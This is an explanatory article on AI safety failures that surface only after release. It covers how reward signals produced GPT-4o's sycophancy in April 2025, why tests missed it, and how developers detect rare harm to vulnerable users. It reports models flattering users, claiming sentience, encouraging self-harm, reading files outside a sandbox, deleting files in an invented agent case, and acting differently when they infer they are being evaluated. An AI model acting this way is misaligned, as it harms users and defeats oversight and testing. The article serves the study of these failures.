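# AI Safety Failures That Appear Only After Release, and the Slow Feedback They Give Researchers

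## How models are tested, released and corrected

A post-release safety failure is harmful or unintended behaviour by an AI model that its developer's tests miss and that is discovered only when people use the model. For example, an assistant may start flattering users into bad decisions after an update, or a coding agent may delete files that nobody asked it to touch. To prevent such failures, researchers must learn partly from post-release signals, which are evidence from real use such as complaints, conversation logs and incident reports. These signals tend to come late.

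That matters for safety research, which aims to keep models from causing harm or acting against the intentions of their developers and users. Capabilities research aims to make models able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply, and much of it produces results before anyone outside the laboratory has used the model.

### From training to release

Developers begin building a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with pre-training. They run a vast amount of text through a neural network and adjust billions of internal numbers until the network predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a routine update, developers start from an existing model instead of repeating pre-training, and redo the later stage, post-training,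 which turns a predictor of text into an assistant with a certain manner.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which discusses a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days, describes how OpenAI post-trains its models. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of good responses written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the training system scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from reward signals, each of which is a numerical measure of one quality, such as correctness, safety, or whether users like the answer.

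In the simplest arrangement the total score is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each r is the score on one signal and each w is the weight that the developer gives it. The weights matter as much as the signals do. As an illustrative calculation, take two answers to the same question. Answer A scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for being liked; answer B scores 0.6 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on liking, A wins by 0.88 to 0.68. With equal weights B wins by 0.80 to 0.70, and training now pushes the model towards the pleasing answer, although nobody has touched the measure of correctness.

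The developer then tests the finished candidate, mostly without real users. An offline evaluation is a fixed test that a developer runs on a model away from live use, such as a set of maths problems or a few thousand prompts whose answers a second model marks. GitHub, whose coding assistant Copilot offers a choice of models, runs such tests before it changes anything in the live service. They are easy to repeat, and because the questions stay the same, the developer can compare versions. OpenAI treats them as a proxy for how useful a model will be, and their weakness is that they measure this only indirectly.

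Experts at OpenAI also spend a good deal of time talking to the candidate model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI uses separate safety evaluations to decide whether to release the model. In the spring of 2025, these dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most powerful models, it added checks for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to find failures.

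The A/B test is the first test that involves live users. The developer gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the versions. But the developer can compare only what it records, and OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A version that gave people worse advice but pleased them more would do well on all of these measures.

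Testing has grown since then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company tested snapshots of the model throughout post-training as well as the final version. One automated audit ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. In each session, one model played the user and another judged the tested model's behaviour on several dozen scales. Even so, it was an outside partner who caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. Anthropic also publishes a list of things its audit probably misses.

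After testing, the developer releases the model either to everyone at once or in a staged rollout. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a growing share of users and checks for problems between steps.

### The loop from failure to correction

Suppose an update makes a coding agent (a model that runs commands on a user's computer) delete old files whenever the disk fills up during a task. Six things have to happen before the developer can call the problem solved. The case and all its numbers are invented.

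| Step | In the invented case | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs | A user with a nearly full disk runs a long task | 1 |
| Someone notices it | Support staff connect a handful of complaints that had looked like users' own mistakes | 12 |
| Researchers trace it to a cause | Training had rewarded finished tasks and never penalised deletions | 5 |
| They reproduce it | On a test machine with a full disk, the agent deletes files in 4 of 100 runs | 2 |
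| They fix it | A new round of post-training penalises deletions | 7 |
| They confirm the fix | The test machine keeps its files and the complaints stop | 10 |

Loop time is the time from a change in a model to a confirmed correction of the failure that the change caused. It is the sum of the six delays,

L = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆,

which comes to 37 days here. Real cases are messier. Engineers often reproduce a failure before they understand it, and a developer in a hurry may act first and look for the cause afterwards, by means of a rollback, which replaces the released version with the one before it.

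Repairs also differ in speed, because a developer can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, much faster than it can retrain the model. The same failure can therefore have a short loop time for a patch and a longer one for a lasting fix. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had addressed several weaknesses, some in child safety, largely by changing the system prompt, and it left fixing them through training to future releases.

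The last delay is confirming that a fix worked. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing n conversations in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So for a failure that used to occur once in 200,000 conversations, a developer needs about 600,000 conversations without it to say with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all (this calculation and the next are illustrative). On the test machine, where the agent deleted files in 4 of 100 runs, about 75 runs without the failure are enough, and they take an afternoon. But these runs cover only the circumstances that the machine reproduces, and the real cause may have other triggers.

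### An experiment with a same-day score

By contrast, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent to look for better ways of training a small language model, Fortune (2026) reported. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a simple cycle in which the agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, reads one number, keeps or undoes the edit, and starts again. The number measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training. The agent can use it to detect a bad change or confirm a good one without waiting for users to encounter a problem.

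Not all capabilities work is this quick, since a full pre-training run takes weeks or months. But safety researchers have to wait for training too, so the difference is how long each group waits for feedback after training ends.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast capabilities research with alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with whether a model acts as its developers intend. Capabilities researchers mostly aim at properties that are easy to measure, so they can train a model, score it, adjust it and repeat. The best evidence about alignment would be whether a model misbehaves in real use, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this evidence is unavailable and that researchers must rely on proxies. They are considering very powerful future systems, which would be too dangerous to release and observe because a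 single misstep could be catastrophic. For everyday failures of present products, researchers do get this evidence, but only after someone has been harmed.

The contrast has a large exception on the safety side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that already had benchmarks. One was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Each attempted fix took about 30 minutes of training on a small model, software scored the result, and a run lasted at most 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten failures, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This loop is nearly as fast as Karpathy's. But the 48 hours don't include the earlier work by other people who noticed sycophancy, described it and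 built the tests. They also don't include checking whether a fix holds up with real users, which benchmark scores can only estimate. Much of the delay in safety research therefore probably comes before a good test exists and after the model has passed it.

### Why a failure can pass every test

The simplest reason a failure appears only after release is that nobody tested for it. A developer may check that a new version of a model gives sound legal information and refuses to help with fraud, but miss that it has started telling people it has saved their documents when it has not. (This example and the three that follow are invented.) One run of the right test would have exposed the fault, but nobody had thought to write one. Bengio and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind. Researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more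 likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same as those of more reliable models. A gap like this causes one long delay, after which the developer has a test for the fault.

Other failures are too rare to show up reliably in a test sample. An assistant might, for example, misplace the decimal point in a child's dose of medicine once in ten million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a method in which a new model responds to samples of past real conversations, and the company concedes that a run of a million samples would probably miss a failure this rare. The expected number of cases in such a run is 0.1, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. If the assistant had 70 million conversations a week, again as an illustration,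 the error would occur about seven times a week. Running more tests increases the expected number of cases only in proportion to the number of tests. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing, because some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of audit sessions could measure them reliably.

A failure may also appear only during a long interaction, or when the outside world changes while the model acts. For example, a travel agent program might have worked on a booking for an hour when the airline's website stalls. The program tries again and pays for the flight twice. Testing would miss this if the developer's practice website never stalls and the standard test stops after the first few steps. *Beyond Static Snapshots*, a 2026 taxonomy of evaluation failures, uses the term "scope invalidity" for cases where evaluators assess single outputs although the deployed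 product works through many steps. Anthropic's list of blind spots includes very long sessions and scenarios with several models working together. According to OpenAI, realistic tests are difficult to build because one session of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of calls to other software, and the test has to imitate them all.

Finally, the users or the uses may have changed since the developer chose its tests. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on adults' questions, and schools then adopt it. Its frank answers about dieting now reach thirteen-year-olds, even though the tests were sound for the users the developer had in mind. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main concern of its safety work. Better models can also cause such a shift, because people try new things with them.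 When that happens, even very recent usage records describe how people behaved before the change.

Even a test that targets the right failure can give misleading results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so a good result may not hold after release.

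This dependence on post-release signals makes safety research slower and harder to automate, but the two effects may well differ in size. In the invented case, an AI agent that read every complaint on the night it came in might cut the time taken to notice the problem from twelve days to one. It could not shorten the day that passed before the first user's disk filled up, and that first wait can be much longer for a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

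## Explaining why a bad update passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

A failure can also get past every check even when it is common from the first day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and people complained almost at once that it flattered them absurdly. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer report on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds employees' recollections, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

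### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

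OpenAI staff watched usage data and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, 27 April, they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

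The bad update took about three days to detect and about two more to remove. That was quick, probably in part because the change was sudden and annoyed people who post a lot online.

The rollback didn't end the problem, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But OpenAI did not want to go back further, because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. GPT-5, which was retrained to be less sycophantic, came out on 7 August. Counting from the start of the April rollout, the loop time was therefore about five days for the emergency repair and 105 days for the lasting one, or more than four months if the count starts with the March version.

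### How the training came to favour flattery

OpenAI built each GPT-4o update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. In April the adjustments included better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

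The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new signal can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same, because it then makes up a smaller share of the total reward.

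An invented example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let D be the total reward for a flattering answer minus the total reward for an honest answer to the same question. Training pushes the model towards flattery whenever D is above zero. Suppose that D starts at −0.10, and that three changes raise it by 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. With any one of them alone, D stays negative, at −0.04, −0.06 or −0.07. With all three,

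D = −0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.03 = +0.03,

and the model learns to flatter. An engineer who tracked sycophancy would have seen the margin shrink with the very first change. An engineer who tracked only usefulness would have seen three improvements.

How much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy is still a matter of judgement, because neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI words its own explanation more cautiously, and says only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

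Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a misleading reward because people give them right after reading an answer. If ChatGPT praises someone's plan to resign without another job, that person gives a thumbs-up within seconds, but any regret they feel months later never enters the training data. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

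Experiments have given conflicting results on how much people like flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. By contrast, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic and social decisions. When the researchers instructed a model to be more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again.

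Differences in what the studies compared may explain the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a standard model, which was already sycophantic, and they suggest that current models may be close to the amount of validation that users like best. Cheng and colleagues, as they describe it, compared a sycophantic model with one set up to avoid sycophancy. If approval rises with flattery up to some point and then falls, both results make sense. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would then still encourage an honest model to flatter users, and would discourage flattery only beyond that point.

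### Why each check passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the new model generally did well on them. None of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations also missed the problem because they focused on malicious users, and sycophancy affects ordinary users, such as someone asking about a bad business idea.

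Tests with fixed prompts may also have understated the problem, because such prompts usually contain no information about a particular user. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that used people's everyday conversations with a model. Adding this context made four of five models more agreeable, and a short stored profile of the user had the largest effect. A chatbot tested without any history may therefore seem less agreeable than it is with regular users.

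The A/B tests should have caught the problem, since they involved real people. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

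But the A/B tests counted thumbs ratings, which were also part of the reward in training. The tests therefore missed the same problems as the training and could not serve as an independent check on it.

The remaining check was the expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had recognized the problem as sycophancy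 before the release.

Managers went with the good test results despite these objections, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer, wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is fair, but easier to see afterwards. OpenAI has not said how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned out fine, and a company can't hold back every model that feels odd to somebody. The testers' main difficulty was that they had only an impression to set against measured gains, and a sycophancy score would have given them measured evidence too.

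### Whether it took real users to find the fault

OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it to spot subtle changes in tone or style. The record of published tests supports this to some extent, because the tests of the time measured a narrower behaviour than the one that angered users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts in its survey of earlier work that Perez and colleagues had checked whether models repeat the answer a user prefers. Sharma and colleagues had checked whether five assistants echo users' views, give way to them on facts or copy their mistakes. A model could do fairly well on such tests and still praise the idea of the soggy cereal cafe. ELEPHANT, a benchmark for excessive validation of the way users want to see themselves, appeared at a conference only in 2026.

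Still, the case that OpenAI could have caught the fault offline is stronger. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it had started but not finished developing sycophancy tests. A researcher could extend the older tests to empty praise without live users, using a list of bad business plans and weak poems and a grader that judges whether the model's praise is deserved.

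It would not have needed many prompts either, because flattery is common. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery occurs in 10% of the old version's answers and 20% of the new version's. About 200 graded answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

OpenAI's later results suggest that this kind of test predicts what happens in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score, where lower is better, on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy in randomly sampled answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so the offline test nearly matched the size of the live improvement. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training.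 If the same kind of grader produced the offline and live figures, an error in how it measures sycophancy would affect both.

Real users had also tried HH in the A/B test before the full release, and their ratings and habits favored it. Written complaints, in which people could explain what they disliked, exposed the problem. Live use therefore helped mainly by showing OpenAI which question to ask.

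The delay in this case came mostly from a missing test for a known problem. An AI agent could have run such a test on every candidate overnight, once somebody had decided that flattery was a reason to stop a release. OpenAI had not made that decision in April 2025, and faster experiments would not have changed that.

Measuring a model in live use is still useful even with a good offline test. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that its offline evaluations concentrate on difficult conversations near the worst case, while online measurements can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour has shifted. A developer with only the offline score can tell which of two versions is worse, but not how many people are getting bad advice.

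### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two accounts, OpenAI committed itself to a long list of changes:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
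- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before its release and comment on it directly.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would revise how it uses feedback, with heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction, and adjust its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.
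- It would let users choose among several default personalities.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little.

OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. It published a sycophancy score for GPT-5 and trained the model against sycophancy instead of relying on the system prompt, which has less effect. By September 2026 it had gone further with its strongest model, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could block that model even from internal use.

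The commercial incentive to flatter users remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A developer under that kind of pressure needs a sycophancy test that can stop a release, because the more pleasing model will tend to score better on the developer's other metrics.

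### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy as blatant as GPT-4o's in April 2025 has become less common, at least in the products researchers have compared directly. Milder forms are still widespread and have declined unevenly.

The clearest improvement is at OpenAI. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April 2026, tested models through the chat interface that ordinary users see. It found less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, though substantial levels of bad behaviour remained in the updated models. The researchers also tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and got opposite results, so an outside measurement can go out of date quickly.

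Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real use. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 38,000 of these were requests for personal guidance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude's answer, the rate was 18%, twice the rate in conversations without pushback. By a rough calculation, 9% of 38,000 is about 3,400 conversations, or one in 190 of the whole sample. That fraction is small, but in a service with millions of users it amounts to many people.

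Anthropic then used what it had learned about pushback to write artificial relationship conversations for training. It tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else had changed between the two models. A Claude model graded the conversations and may have misjudged some of them.

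Progress is harder to find across the wider market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Their main test model, whose sycophancy was about average for the market, gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's models, found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in the Gemini 2.0 generation to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The first and last scores are statistically indistinguishable, so the audit found no net improvement over two generations. The rise in 2.5 was small on average and concentrated in certain models and kinds of question.

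A sycophantic answer doesn't always lead to a worse decision. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the standard model moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because the model gave them useful information as well as agreement. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit. The experiment mostly used set tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, so the results may not carry over to a quarrel with a partner. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, looked at personal conduct and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

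Whether sycophancy has shrunk also depends on which kind is measured. Queen and Zou (2026) repeated older experiments on 20 models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They found that models now seldom abandon a correct answer just because a user challenges it, but adjust praise to a user's preferences more than before. A likely reason is that developers can check factual answers against a key and train on the result. They have no such key for how much praise a poem deserves, and users who wrote the poem are poor judges of it.

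## Detecting rare harm to vulnerable users

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within about three days because the behaviour was common and many people complained in public. A chatbot that harms only a few people produces much weaker signals. If it repeatedly agrees with a man that his neighbours are spying on him, he may be the only witness, and he may find the conversations comforting.

OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so an employee who read 1,000 random messages would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one. These conversations are also private. A relative or doctor may see that someone is unwell without learning about the chatbot, while the developer has the transcript but doesn't know what happened to the person afterwards.

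The harm can also build up slowly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) describes a user who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The early messages in a case like this can look like ordinary help with a story, so a test that scores one answer at a time is unlikely to catch the change.

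People often like the responses that harm them, so they don't complain. Someone who believes he has founded a new branch of mathematics has no reason to press thumbs-down when ChatGPT compares him to a genius. Even disillusioned users can stay attached. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues suspected the chatbot had lied, but told it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

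### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress and how much a recent update to GPT-5 improved the model's responses. The table gives the main figures.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
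| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in live use, compared with the GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Responses passing an automated offline test, before and after the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The 0.15% for suicide is the share of users whose conversations include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages also covers implicit indicators. Some people appear in more than one column. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the first two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. These people showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not estimate how many of them the chatbot made worse.

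To get the figures, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation, describing good and bad responses, and had outside experts review them. It then used the guides to find such conversations in live traffic and to judge ChatGPT's replies. Each offline test used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had picked because models were likely to fail on them. More than 170 clinicians helped. Some wrote ideal responses, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new and older models.

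The three measures of improvement agree on the direction but not on the size. Failures fell from 73% to 8% in the automated test for psychosis and mania, a drop of 89%, compared with a drop of 65% in live use. The clinicians found smaller gains than either. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, so if the August version of GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o, their figures should have been larger than the live ones. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations, so this doesn't prove that the automated measurements overestimated the improvement, but it is a reason not to treat the 65–80% figure as a clinical judgment.

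The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often. They reached the same conclusion about whether a response was desirable in 71–77% of cases, and some of that agreement must be luck. A common correction is the statistic kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As an illustration, take an observed agreement of 74%. If two clinicians each reject half of all responses, chance alone gives 50% agreement and kappa is 0.48. If they each reject only a fifth, chance gives 68% and kappa falls to 0.19. In the second case a model grader trained on one clinician's judgements would often contradict another's.

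As with sycophancy, OpenAI scored the model by the same standard it had used in training, so any gaps in its guides also affect the results. The company also chose what to publish. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, warning that AI companies tend to share information that suggests they have the problem under control. Still, OpenAI published figures that newspapers reported in headlines as a million people in distress, and warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

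### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI had good reason for that warning, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer scans the conversations of 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.07%, or 700, show signs of psychosis or mania. The detector catches 90% of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It then flags

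700 × 0.90 = 630 true cases and 999,300 × 0.01 ≈ 9,990 false ones,

so only about 6% of its flags are right. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detector to a test for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

False alarms limit what a developer can do with a flag. If the developer ended every flagged conversation, it would cut off about 16 people who showed no such signs for each one who did. Some would be novelists, and others would be worried relatives asking on someone's behalf. Human reviewers could sort the flags, but at this rate 800 million weekly users would generate about 8.5 million flags a week.

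Repeated flags are more reliable. If the same detector checks two separate conversations from each user and its errors are independent, it flags both for 567 of the 700 true cases and for only about 100 other people, so 85% of the users flagged twice are true cases. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a novelist who is wrongly flagged once will probably be wrongly flagged again.

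The same arithmetic makes it hard to estimate prevalence. The share of users flagged is

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity),

where p is the true prevalence. In the example f is 1.06%, about 15 times the true figure. A developer that knows its detector's error rates can solve the equation for p and get 0.07% back. But if it believes that the specificity is 99.05% when it is really 99%, it will get about 0.13%, nearly double the truth. To measure specificity that precisely, people have to check a very large number of ordinary conversations by hand.

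A developer watching for a regression has a similar problem. If an update doubled the number of true cases, the total number of flags would rise by only 6%. A drop in the detector's specificity from 99% to 98.94% would cause about the same rise, perhaps because a new television series led more people to role-play conspiracies. Even an AI agent that counted the flags every hour would need a well-checked sample to tell these explanations apart.

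### Chat logs from 19 people

Moore and colleagues instead started with people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. From September 2025 to January 2026 they collected chat logs through an online survey advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, could not easily be parsed or showed no signs of delusion. This left 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 people. Where the logs recorded the model, 81% of the messages involved GPT-4o and about 12% GPT-5.

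After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes, which are labels for things a user or chatbot does in a message:

- Six codes cover sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas have historic importance or explaining away evidence against them.
- Four cover romantic or friendly attachment, on either side.
- Eight cover suicide, self-harm and violence, including whether the chatbot discouraged or encouraged them.
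- Eight cover delusional content, such as a chatbot's claim to be conscious.
- Two cover a user's isolation and mental health diagnoses.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then applied the codes to all the messages, using the three previous messages as context for each. The researchers checked its work by labelling 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched their majority label 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the researchers. But the researchers confirmed only 61% of its positive labels, so for the two most sensitive codes, two of them read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

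More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by these codes (the paper's introduction says more than 80%). Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

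The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, with a third of cases in two places and 17% in another. The 17% may be a mix-up with the figure for discouragement. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

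The most awkward result for developers is that conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They went on more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. A developer that judged a new version by how much people used it could count these longer conversations as an improvement.

These figures don't show how common such harm is, because the participants came forward believing a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers then removed logs without delusions. The sample is also skewed toward two people, who contributed 48% of the messages. Estimating prevalence would require sampling users at random, much as OpenAI did with its traffic, and then assessing their wellbeing.

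The study can't establish cause either. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep a user talking, but a user who is already infatuated would both talk longer and elicit more such declarations. The researchers had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well, and no medical records to show who had been ill before. Moore and colleagues say that their results are correlations and that several of the codes also describe harmless conversations. They cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review makes the concern more credible, but it can't establish cause.

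The logs are most useful for deciding what to test. A researcher might already have tested whether a chatbot agrees with an obviously delusional statement, but the logs give reason to also test whether it claims to be sentient after hundreds of affectionate messages. Moore and colleagues propose testing new models in simulated conversations of this kind.

### From first reports to changed models

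Court records and press reports give a rough chronology of how this harm became public. Most of the lawsuits' claims about ChatGPT's effects remain unproven.

- October 2024: Two law firms filed what they call the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company, over a chatbot made by Character.AI. They describe it in a memorandum on file with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).
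- June 2025: The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had kept up fictional role-play with some vulnerable users for days or weeks, until they believed it, as Raicu recounts.
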